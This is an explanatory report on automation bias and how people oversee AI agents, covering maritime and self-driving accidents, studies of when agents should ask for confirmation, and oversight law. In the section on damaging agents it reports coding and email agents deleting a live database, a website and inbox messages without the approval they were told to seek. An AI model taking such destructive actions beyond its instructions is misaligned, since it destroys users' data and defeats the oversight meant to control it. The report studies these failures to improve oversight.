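Even the advanced programmers left more than four in ten silent errors in place. Experts can know what to test and still not run the test, and they may not know a fact that is missing from the screen. A travel agent with 30 years' experience would notice a connection that was too tight but would not know that the Edinburgh meeting had moved to March. The employee would know about the move but might not know enough about trains to notice the tight connection.

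### Do results on code apply to purchases, forms and messages?

Code is easier to check than a purchase in one respect, because a programmer can run it as often as they like before anyone depends on it, while a traveller can't try out a non-refundable train ticket before buying it. The programmers also had all the requirements in writing, while some of a traveller's requirements are in their emails and others are not written down.

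Code is harder to review in another respect, because it has to work for every input and the reviewer must imagine cases that have not come up yet, such as two classes that meet at the same minute. A booking has to be right only once, and the employee can check it against the organisers' latest message. People will therefore probably catch more errors in purchases than in code when they know the relevant fact, and perhaps fewer when the fact is somewhere they do not think to look. The pizza orders and aquarium tickets fit this, since people could see what was in the basket, but most never saw the assumptions behind the ticket price. However, the agent was probably also better at ordering pizza, so the difference in final results cannot all be due to the reviewers.

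Forms fall somewhere in between. People watching the agent usually dealt with a pre-ticked box when it came up, but they may not notice the same box on a completed form, among 30 other answers that the agent filled in correctly. The programmers' results are a reason for caution, because a form can pass the website's validation with an answer of the right type in every field and still contain false answers, much as code can pass a basic check and still be wrong.

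With messages, it is often unclear what counts as an error. An agent's email to a client may have the right facts and still promise more than the sender would like. Even in the web tasks, people changed their minds about what they wanted once they saw the results. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and decided that five was enough. That would count as a failure under a strict marking scheme, but it isn't over-reliance, because the participant knew a recipe was missing. To measure what people miss in messages, a researcher would have to ask them what they want to say, to whom and with what commitments, before the agent writes the draft, because reading it may change their answer.

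## What has this led to outside the laboratory, and who is held responsible?

In the experiments, people who missed errors lost at most a bonus. In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground. Its navigation system had failed near the start of the voyage, and the officers had spent more than a day confirming the system's output.

### The voyage of the Royal Majesty

The ship left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June with 1,509 people on board. An autopilot steered it along a programmed route, using positions from a GPS receiver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed what happened next in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

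About an hour after departure, the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one and the ship's heading and speed. These estimates did not correct for wind and current, which slowly pushed the ship west-southwest while the display showed it on its route. At 10.25 the next evening the ship hit a sandbank near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where the officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

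The receiver signaled the change by chirping for one second and displaying "SOL" and "DR" in small letters. But the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, and the installer had not connected it to a louder alarm. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's makers had not programmed it to read that mark, because they did not expect a GPS receiver without a satellite signal to keep sending positions.

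The crew had many other chances to discover the problem.

| Available check | Why it did not alert the crew |
|---|---|
| "SOL" and "DR" on the receiver | The officers knew what the letters meant, but did not notice them when reading positions from the same screen |
| The autopilot's position alarm | It compared the receiver's estimate with the autopilot's own, and both used the same compass and speed data |
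| Hourly positions on a paper chart | The officers took them from the GPS receiver |
| Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system | The officers treated it as a backup in case GPS failed |
| The depth alarm | It was still on its harbour setting of 0 metres instead of the usual 3 |
| The first buoy on the route | A different buoy appeared on the radar at about the expected time and place |
| The second buoy | It never appeared, but the second officer told the captain he had seen it |
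| Lookouts' reports of red lights, then of blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledged them and did nothing |
| The radar | The second officer had set it to a range of six miles, too short to show Nantucket |
| A radio call from a fishing boat | It gave a position some 17 miles from where the second officer believed the ship to be |

Several of these checks could not have worked because they relied on the receiver they were meant to check. When the officers plotted the position by hand every hour, they were copying the receiver's error onto paper. The captain came to the bridge repeatedly and compared the chart with the electronic map, but the two agreed because both used the receiver's position. The calendar check in the Edinburgh booking has the same flaw.

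Loran-C was independent of GPS and gave the correct position when the crew consulted it after the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two at 5 and 6 that evening and found a difference of about a mile. By then the ship was probably more than ten miles off its route, so a proper comparison should have shown a much larger gap. The NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the two systems. The chief officer may have been protecting himself, or he may have sincerely remembered a check he had not made properly, as the pilots in Mosier's simulator remembered signs of a fire.

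The chief officer's mistake about the first buoy is easier to understand. A radar target appeared at about the time, bearing and distance he expected. It was probably a buoy marking a wreck, about 15 miles from the one he was looking for. Glare from the setting sun kept him from confirming it by eye. When the captain telephoned to ask about the buoy, the chief officer said they had passed it and that he had detected it on radar. The captain did not ask whether anyone had seen it.

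The second officer testified that he had reported the next buoy without seeing it because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He inferred from the GPS that the buoy must be there, so he did not use the buoy to check whether the GPS was right.

The officers' experience may have made things worse. The receiver had lost its signal before, usually for a few minutes, and each time the electronic map had jumped about and the autopilot's alarm had sounded. The officers had learned to recognise one kind of failure, so a steady map and a silent alarm seemed to mean that the positions were accurate. The NTSB also suggested that more than three years of reliable service had made a second source of position seem unnecessary.

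### A test car in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a cyclist and an unknown object, and never predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard in that situation and to rely on the human operator.

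The operator was looking down, and phone records showed a television programme streaming throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself.

About five months earlier, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Its supervisors rarely watched the recordings from the cameras that faced the operators. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

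The crash is less like a final confirmation than the grounding is, because nobody asked the operator to approve anything and there was very little time to act. It resembles the experiments in which people had to watch for rare failures.

### Drivers who followed their navigation devices

For *Understanding "Death by GPS"* (2017), Lin, Kuehl and colleagues collected 158 news reports of serious incidents involving satellite navigation. The incidents included 52 deaths. Crashes made up 57% of the incidents, and in another 20% people became stranded, sometimes for days. Where the reports made clear whether the driver was local, 78% involved drivers from outside the area. One of these drivers drove into a swamp and explained, "I don't know the area at all, so I just thought it was okay".

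Like a user who has left the earlier steps to an agent, that driver had little local knowledge to check the instruction against. Other drivers had the evidence in front of them but did not use it in time. One turned onto a railway line beside a motorway entrance, drove ten kilometres along the track and jumped out before a train destroyed the car.

But not all 158 incidents were cases of automation bias. Some drivers crashed because they were adjusting the device, which is distraction. Among the incidents with an identifiable technical cause, about half involved missing or incorrect information about the road, such as the height of a bridge. A lorry driver who hits a low bridge has over-relied on the device if he ignored a warning sign, but not if there was no sign to read.

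### When an AI agent did the damage, had anyone approved it?

News reports about destructive AI agents often leave out whether the user approved the action. In several of the best-known cases, the agent never asked for approval. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no further changes. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting on an email inbox. It began deleting messages without confirming, and Yue had to run to another computer to stop it. She had become complacent about whether the agent would ask first. Yue blamed overconfidence, because the agent had worked well for weeks on a smaller test inbox.

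Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course site DataTalks.Club, described a case that comes much closer to a mistaken approval. In early 2026, he was using Claude Code to remove some duplicate cloud resources. The agent wrote that it would delete them with Terraform, the tool that had created them. That seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it continue. But in an earlier step the agent had loaded an old file that described the live site, so the command deleted the site and its database, which held two and a half years of students' work. Amazon later restored the data from a backup.

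As in the Edinburgh booking, the last step was reasonable if the earlier ones were right. Grigorev would have seen the danger only if he had asked which file the command was using. However, he decided not to interrupt, which is a little different from pressing an "approve" button.

Cases in which the user approved the damaging action seem to be a minority. In the reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* draws on, users had more often let the agent act without asking than approved a prompt that hid the danger. But people may be less willing to publish a story in which they approved the damage themselves, so the true share of these cases could be higher.

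Companies and outsiders can disagree about whether a failure was the fault of the system or its user. In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had interrupted one of the company's cloud services by deleting and recreating part of it. Amazon replied that this was "user error, not AI error". It said Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer involved had broader access than expected.

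### What accident reports cannot show

Accident reports cannot show how risky it was for ships' officers to plot positions from GPS and ignore Loran-C, because they leave out the voyages on which officers did this and arrived safely. Similarly, Uber's test cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, but nobody knows on how many of those trips the operator was looking at a phone. The reports also don't show how many ships satellite navigation has kept off sandbanks.

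Lin and colleagues searched only for English-language news reports about navigation devices, and they warn that newspapers may favour fatal accidents. Their figures cover only incidents that reached the news, so they cannot be used to estimate the risk of following a device.

Investigators also know the outcome. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who had been told the outcome of an event judged it to have been more predictable than people who had not. The chief officer's reading of the radar target looks like an obvious mistake now, but at the time the target appeared where he expected a buoy. The red lights, however, should have puzzled the second officer whatever happened later, because they were not normally visible from the route.

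Accident reports are still useful for showing how a failure got past a series of checks, which most experiments are too short to include. No laboratory study covered here has anything like the ten missed chances to catch the failure on the *Royal Majesty*.

### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, people often blame whoever was supposed to be supervising the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator with limited control takes the blame for a failure of the whole system, which protects the technology and its designers.

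One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Newspapers blamed human error, and operators had made the accident worse by shutting off pumps. But the control room had no direct display of the amount of cooling water, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. Managers had also chosen to keep the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

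Elish opens with the Tempe crash and notes that the operator might face criminal charges. Prosecutors later charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide but declined to charge Uber. According to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Vasquez's lawyers disputed that the television programme was the distraction and said Vasquez had been looking at work messages on another phone. They also argued that with only one employee in the car, an accident would eventually happen.

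The Tempe case only partly fits Elish's argument. The operator's main task was to watch the road, and doing so would have left enough time to prevent the crash. The operator therefore had real control, even though people are known to be bad at such tasks. The second officer of the *Royal Majesty* also misled his captain, and the design of the alarms does not excuse that. Elish's argument is stronger against the idea that these people's faults fully explain the accidents. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause in Tempe and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing cause, but only the operator was convicted. For the grounding of the *Royal Majesty*, the NTSB included the officers' over-reliance on automation, their training and the design of the equipment in a single statement of probable cause.

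The two institutions also had different jobs. The NTSB investigates to prevent further accidents and does not assign blame or legal liability, so its findings do not settle who deserved punishment.

### Does requiring a human approver help?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used in government, and argues that they have two flaws. First, they depend on people recognising and correcting an algorithm's mistakes, which research suggests people mostly cannot do reliably. Second, because a human reviewer makes a system look safe, the policies help agencies justify using algorithms that they should perhaps not use at all. Green would require an agency to show that its proposed oversight works before it adopts an algorithm.

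Catching mistakes is only one reason to keep an approver. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish several reasons for involving a person, including having someone who can be held accountable. If a council wrongly stops a family's benefits, the family needs someone who has to explain the decision and has the authority to reverse it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias warned in 2004 that learning machines could leave a "responsibility gap", because their makers cannot fully predict what they will do. Without a named official, each party might blame another.

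This is a good reason to name someone, but it does not show that the person should be whoever clicked the last button. An official who can question the system, delay a decision and have the software withdrawn bears much more responsibility than a clerk with 40 seconds for each case. Naming the clerk may not improve checking either, since extra accountability had no significant effect on the pilots in Mosier's experiment. The person named could instead be a manager who chose the software and set the workload.

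The European Union's AI Act is unusual in mentioning automation bias by name. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants or decide on loans, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The maker must also enable them to stay aware that people tend to rely on the output automatically or too much.

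The AI Act's awareness requirement is modest. Skitka's students knew that their aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong instructions. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the Act concentrates on the maker's duty to enable awareness and does too little about the causes of the bias that lie in a system's design and the setting where people use it.

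Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Separate confirmation matters because Skitka's two-person crews, who shared one screen and one set of warnings, did no better than people working alone.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force that July postponed them. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They would not cover the Edinburgh booking, because arranging a business trip is not a high-risk use under the Act.

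### Who pays for a purchase the user confirmed?

Under payment law, liability depends mostly on whether the customer consented to the payment, and a final confirmation is strong evidence of consent. Under Britain's Payment Services Regulations, a bank must generally refund a payment that the customer did not authorise. The employee did authorise the £400 payment, although for the wrong month. American rules on electronic transfers similarly protect people against transfers that someone else makes without their authority. Neither set of rules was written with AI agents in mind, and how they apply is less clear when an agent pays without a confirmation or spends more than the user allowed.

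Payment companies have focused on recording what the user agreed to. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, a shared technical standard for purchases made by AI agents, with Mastercard, PayPal and dozens of other companies. If the user is present to confirm a purchase, their device signs a digital record of the exact items and price. Otherwise, the record contains the instructions and limits the user gave the agent in advance. Google says these records can be used to settle who is accountable if a purchase goes wrong.

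For the trip to Edinburgh, a signed basket would show that the employee approved trains and a hotel for 9 to 11 February. That would protect the railway and the hotel, which supplied what the basket listed, but it would do little for the employee. A record of the original request, to arrange travel to the meeting, would help the employee more in a dispute with the company that made the agent, because it would show that the agent chose the month.

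Consumer regulators have said more about agents that work for sellers. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority told businesses in 2026 that they are responsible under consumer law for what their AI agents do, even if another company supplied the agent. If a railway's agent had misled the employee about the dates of a ticket, the railway could not simply blame the software. In the Edinburgh case, the agent was working for the buyer, and its mistake came from the buyer's inbox.

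## At which points in a task should an agent ask?

The agent in the Edinburgh case asked for approval only at the end, but it could have asked before every action, once it had a plan, or at chosen points. People combine these approaches. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who set limits in advance, plan with the agent, watch it work and review the result. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 30.8% of respondents said they reviewed an agent's changes step by step.

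The timing of a question affects which mistakes the user can catch. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of one action. The plan for the Edinburgh trip would list "set the travel dates", and the employee would have no reason to object. A question right after step two would show them "February" while the mistake was still easy to fix. By step eight, fixing it would mean repeating most of the booking.

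### What people do when an agent goes wrong

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) looked for the best moments for an agent to ask. They began by watching eight people use three existing agents for five tasks, including booking travel and filling a shopping cart. Seven disliked being asked only at the end.

Most participants first compared the final screen with what they had wanted (confirmation). If it looked wrong, they went back through the agent's history from the beginning to find the first bad step (diagnosis). They then told the agent how to fix that step (correction) and waited while it repeated everything from there on (redo). All 40 trials reached confirmation, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction. In one mistake, much like the one in the Edinburgh booking, the agent logged a click on 4 July but the screenshot showed 9 July.

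### How the model chooses when to ask

The model calculates which confirmation points minimise the expected time to finish the task correctly. Its inputs are the probability that the agent gets each step right and four durations: *c* for confirming the work so far, *d* for inspecting one step during diagnosis, *f* for explaining a correction, and *r* for the agent to redo one step. These can differ from step to step, but the formula is simpler if they are constant.

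Suppose the user last confirmed the work after step *i*, and the agent will next ask after step *j*. The expected time from there to the end of the task is:

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *P* × *V*(*j*) + Σ *Q*(*m*) × [(*m* − *i*)*d* + *f* + (*j* − *m* + 1)*r* + *V*(*m* − 1)]

*P* is the probability that every step since *i* is right. In that case, the user spends *c* confirming and the task continues from *j*. *V*(*j*) is the shortest expected time from that point to the end. *Q*(*m*) is the probability that the first mistake is at step *m*. The user then inspects the steps up to *m* and explains the correction, the agent redoes steps *m* to *j*, and the task continues from the last correct step, *m* − 1. The sum covers every step where the first mistake could be.

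A computer solves this by working backwards from the last step. There is always a confirmation at the end, so after step seven of the trip the only choice is to ask after step eight. For the point after step six, the computer compares asking after step seven with going straight to step eight, and keeps the quicker option. It does the same for each earlier step, back to the start. The time spent explaining corrections does not affect the choice, because the user has to correct every mistake no matter when they find it.

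### The trip to Edinburgh

Suppose the employee takes 10 seconds to confirm and 3 seconds to inspect a step, and the agent takes 20 seconds to redo one. Zhou and colleagues used similar values for some of their tasks. For simplicity, suppose also that only the date can be wrong, that one correction fixes it, and that the employee confirms the corrected version.

If the agent asks only at the end, the employee spends 10 seconds confirming. If the date is wrong, they also inspect two steps (6 seconds), wait while the agent redoes seven (140 seconds) and confirm again (10 seconds). With a 20% chance of a wrong date, the expected time is 10 + 0.2 × 156, or about 41 seconds. An extra confirmation after step two adds 10 seconds, but if the date is wrong, the agent redoes only one step instead of seven.

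| When the agent asks | Date wrong 20% of the time | Date wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 87 seconds | 80 seconds |
| After step two and at the end | 27 seconds | 20 seconds |
| After step four and at the end | 35 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Only at the end | 41 seconds | 12 seconds |

These times leave out the agent's first run and the explanation of the correction, which are the same in every row. The extra question after step two takes 10 seconds and saves 120 seconds of repeated work when the date is wrong, so asking it saves time on average if the date is wrong more than 10/120, or about 8%, of the time.

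The full model also allows for mistakes at other steps and for repairs that fail. If each step has a 12.5% chance of being wrong, as Zhou and colleagues assumed for shopping, the quickest schedule in the model is for the agent to ask after steps two, four, six and eight. The expected time is about 89 seconds, compared with 136 seconds if the agent asks only at the end. If each step is 99% reliable, asking once at the end is quickest. Zhou and colleagues found that asking once at the end was also quickest for a 16-step image-editing task.

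### What 48 people did with the model's schedule

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's intermediate confirmations and once with a single confirmation at the end. The intermediate confirmations reduced the average time from 265 seconds to 229 (13.54%), and 39 participants (81%) preferred them.

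Intermediate confirmation cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Confirmation therefore helps most with early mistakes, like the wrong date at step two.

The 13.54% figure probably overstates the saving in ordinary use, because every task in the comparison contained a mistake. Even with the low reliability that Zhou and colleagues assumed for shopping, about a third of runs would contain no mistakes, and in those the extra confirmations would only take time. Agents have also become much more reliable since the researchers chose their settings.

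### What if the user misses the mistake?

The researchers assume in their model that a user who confirms always notices whether something is wrong. In their own first study, however, participants failed to identify a mistake in five of the 40 trials. In three of those five, they could see that the result was wrong but could not find where the mistake had occurred.

The model also treats everything before a successful confirmation as correct. If the employee overlooks "February" after step two, later confirmations will cover only the later steps. An extra confirmation can therefore do harm by making a wrong date look settled.

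A calculation shows how this could change the best spacing. Suppose, as in the experiment, that the run contains exactly one mistake, equally likely to be at any of the eight steps. The confirmations are evenly spaced, and the times are the same as before. The user has one chance to catch the mistake, and a missed mistake takes ten minutes to fix. The table shows the expected time for three catch rates.

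| Confirmations | Catch rate always 100% | Catch rate always 90% | Catch rate 90%, minus 5 points for each extra confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 124 seconds | 172 seconds | 172 seconds |
| 2 | 88 seconds | 141 seconds | 167 seconds |
| 4 | 85 seconds | 140 seconds | 223 seconds |
| 8 | 113 seconds | 170 seconds | 368 seconds |

With a constant catch rate of 90%, four confirmations are still best, but only by a small margin. If the catch rate falls as the number of confirmations rises, the best number drops to two, so the agent should ask every four steps instead of every two. If a missed mistake takes an hour to fix instead of ten minutes, asking once at the end is best.

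The five-point fall is a made-up figure. In Anthropic's trial, testers refused the dangerous command less often after many prompts, but the trial involved dozens of prompts and compared different people. With a few extra confirmations, the catch rate might even rise, because each one covers less work. Zhou and colleagues found that people spent 38% less time on each confirmation when there were more of them. The researchers interpret this as a sign of a lighter mental burden, but people would also spend less time if they were checking less carefully.

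Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first 25 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When an automated guard sent all 125 actions in the test to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64%, that share fell to 42%. Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue. Nobody has yet measured how reliability declines over successive reviews in people who review agents' actions.

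Zhou and colleagues report how long people took and what they preferred, but not what share of the mistakes they caught. In the survey, 81% agreed that intermediate confirmation reduced errors, but that is an opinion rather than a measured catch rate. A schedule that saves the employee 36 seconds is not worth using if it makes them even slightly more likely to waste £400.

### Approving the plan or the actions

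A plan is quick to read and easy to change, and Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see. But people can approve a plan because it looks well organised. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people did six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking a flight, with a simulated assistant based on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than current ones. Some participants could edit the assistant's plan, some could check and change each action as the assistant worked, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

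The assistant's plan was flawed in three of the tasks. Between 79% and 97% of people who could not edit the plans said they trusted a flawed plan to produce the correct outcome, depending on the task and the group. Being able to edit the plans did not significantly improve people's judgement of the flawed ones. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

Trusting a flawed plan was not always a mistake. The plan for paying a credit card bill fell short of the researchers' standard, but it still led to the right result 78% of the time when nobody intervened. Trust was more clearly a mistake in the currency task. The user wanted two exchanges, and the plan put both in one step, although the assistant could carry out only one action per step. The unedited plan never worked, yet at least 80% of the people who could not change it trusted it. When people could edit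 it, the assistant completed the task correctly only 10% to 13% of the time.

Editing could also make a good plan worse. In an alarm-setting task where the plan was correct, the assistant succeeded 95% of the time when left alone and 75% of the time when people could edit the plan but not the actions.

Checking individual actions helped most in the task involving a trip to Japan. The plan was good, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Approving the plan could not have prevented this, because the assistant chose the itinerary afterwards. It succeeded 6% of the time when left alone and 23% of the time when people could check each action. Across all six tasks, 235 of the 717 attempts with a high-quality plan still ended with the wrong result.

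On average across the six tasks, neither involvement in the plan nor involvement in the actions significantly improved the results, and both made the work more demanding. He and colleagues conclude that involvement in the actions helps more consistently.

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise an agent on live websites to compare four oversight strategies. The strategy affected how much people were exposed to problematic actions.

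### Checking while the agent works

People can check an agent's work while it is running. Many runs last only a minute or two. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) call these waits "micro-waits". They interviewed 12 daily users of agents. Eleven switched to other work during the waits, and ten often watched the agent for mistakes, though they mostly found its log hard to follow.

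Pu and colleagues built a side panel called Sidecar, which lists decisions the agent has made that the user's request did not specify. During the search for trains to Edinburgh, it might show that the agent had chosen 9 to 11 February. The employee could read this without having to answer anything, and stop the agent if the month was wrong.

Sixteen employees of a large technology company tried the panel while making short videos or simple web tools. They spent 13% of their waiting time on other browser tabs with the panel and 35% without it. While the agent was still working, six noticed decisions they did not want. One said the panel revealed "places where I had to make decisions that I didn't think about".

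The panel also made the work more mentally demanding, with a median rating of 5 out of 7 with it and 2.5 without it. The study did not measure whether people caught more errors. Many participants looked at the panel instead of the agent's code, so what they noticed depended partly on which decisions another AI model had picked out. The employee would also have to stay at the screen, though they may have used an agent so they could do something else.

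### When consumer agents ask

Companies mostly decide when an agent should ask by how serious the action is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* summarises OpenAI's rules for Operator, the browser agent it launched in 2025 and later built into ChatGPT. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, which would include paying for a booking. On sensitive sites such as email, it uses a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise it actively, so it should not send or delete messages while the user is away. It refuses some high-risk tasks.

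Google's hotel booking also has a confirmation step, and Amazon's agent platform offers one. Under rules like these, the Edinburgh agent would not ask for approval until it was about to pay.

"Watch mode" might let the employee notice the mistake if the agent read the correspondence on an email site. But it relies on sustained attention, which people find difficult, and even an employee who watched the agent open the older message might see nothing wrong.

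Some researchers count uncertainty as another reason to ask. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends concentrating human attention before changes that are hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, and when an action affects other people. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) proposes that the user and the AI system agree in advance to check in at milestones and when something is ambiguous. Its participants wanted these check-ins to be infrequent and easy to answer. For the Edinburgh trip, the agent could ask once when it finds two messages that give different months, and again before payment.

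### The case for asking only at the end

If an agent asks only one question, at the end of the task, people can leave it alone while it works. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, used an AI model to classify 73,093 Reddit posts about OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email. Users got what mattered to them 68% of the time in posts about how well the agent did its work, but only 29% of the time in posts about the effort of supervising it.

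The users who complained about approvals objected to answering questions during a run, especially about steps they had already approved. They did not mind looking at the agent's work. One had to keep a browser window open to approve each step by hand, because the agent's requests never appeared on the machine where it was running. Another had one rule for outgoing messages, "nothing sends without a human", and was otherwise free to do something else. People who post on Reddit may not be typical users, but their complaints describe a burden that Zhou and colleagues' model leaves out.

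The model also counts all the time the agent spends redoing work as the user's time. Waiting for the agent made up 78% of the total time in the experiment, where participants had nothing else to do. An employee who answers email in the meantime might lose only 5 of every 20 seconds. Asking after step two would then save time only if the date was wrong in more than a third of cases, instead of more than 8%. If the question interrupts an email, the employee loses more than the 10 seconds it takes to answer.

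Some things are also easier to judge when the work is complete. The employee cannot tell whether £400 is reasonable until they know what the trains and hotel cost, and an early departure may make sense only once they see where the hotel is. A final check can also cover the steps that led to the result. In one task in *From Review to Reuse* (2026), some people reviewed the agent's work in an ordinary chat, while others had a display of its workflow that showed each step's inputs and outputs. Ten people with the chat checked only the output, and one of them found the error. With the display, four of the eight people who checked both the output and the workflow found it, but neither of the two who checked only the workflow did. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance.

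The case against is strongest when an early choice affects everything that follows, as the date does. If the agent has noticed both messages, it can ask "February or March?" at step two. The employee can answer in a few seconds without having to find the mistake. But if the agent has read only the older message, it has no reason to ask. A fixed stop after step two would at least show the employee the month before the agent started looking for trains.

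## What makes a person's check more likely to catch an error?

A fixed stop after step two shows the employee "February", but they still have to notice that it is wrong. Their employer could hold them accountable for the booking, warn them that agents make mistakes, have them write down the meeting dates first, or test them with deliberate errors. Researchers have tried versions of all of these, mostly with people judging one piece of advice at a time.

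### Making people answer for their decisions

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used the simulated flight task again and made some students accountable for their work. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) note in *Check the box!* that these students also verified the aid's advice more. It probably matters what people are accountable for, since someone accountable only for speed has little reason to look at the gauges. An employer who praises staff for booking trips quickly may be discouraging them from checking.

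*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar benefit. Fifty-two students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less accurate aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable. Each group had only about 13 students, so the result needs repeating.

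In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no such benefit when they made airline pilots accountable, possibly because people in experiments expect someone to judge them anyway. Kupfer and colleagues say this expectation makes responsibility hard to manipulate. Accountability could have more effect at work, where nobody may look at a booking again for months, but only if someone actually reviews the bookings, which takes time.

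### Telling people that the system makes mistakes

A written notice takes much less work than a review. Kupfer and colleagues tested two notices on 93 people, mostly psychology students, who acted as recruiters. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise the degree title "Magister". Participants could discover these mistakes only by opening the applicants' profiles, and the software logged their time, clicks and the pages they opened.

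One group read that similar systems had made errors and that they should check all the relevant information. A second group read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision, that they had to verify the ratings, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. A third read only how the dashboard worked.

The notice about errors made people check more. In the first task, they opened an average of 15 detailed profile pages, compared with eight in the third group. In the second, they spent 32 seconds reading applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15. But those conversations did not reveal the dashboard's mistakes, and the extra checking did not lead to significantly better choices in either task. On average, every group chose more than four of the five most suitable applicants, which left little room for improvement. The people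 who had read about errors still rated their decisions more highly than the third group did.

The notice about responsibility made people feel more responsible, but they did not check significantly more or choose better applicants. This counts somewhat against the idea that accountability helps, because these participants expected to have to explain themselves. But a paragraph of law may be a weak way to make someone feel answerable.

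*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments on whether warnings stop people from following wrong advice. Participants classified images of invented tissue samples by whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples and got ten wrong. All ten had the same mixture of cells, with a 60–40 majority that people could see for themselves.

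In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives the share of errors people made on the samples the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | With AI and a warning | With AI, no warning | Without AI |
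|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "20% are wrong" | 13% | 29% | Not tested |
| 2. General warning | 17% | About 30% | Not tested |
| 3. The same general warning | 32% | 35% | 4% |

Another group in the first experiment read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, which is the same information. Their error rate was 20%, which was between the other two groups' rates but not significantly different from either.

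The general warning seemed to work well in the second experiment but hardly at all in the third. Across both experiments, warned participants made errors on about 24% of these samples and unwarned participants on about 32%. People working alone did far better than either group. They also made errors on only about 3% of all 60 samples, compared with 6% for warned users of the AI, because the task was easy enough that they hardly needed help.

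In the third experiment, warned people followed the AI even though 85% of them said they had noticed it making errors. They put its error rate at 20% on average, close to the true 17%, but did not apply this knowledge to the sample in front of them. A warning to take care with nearly even mixtures might have helped more. Similarly, the employee would know to check the organisers' messages after reading "Check the dates if a meeting has moved", but not after reading "Agents can make mistakes".

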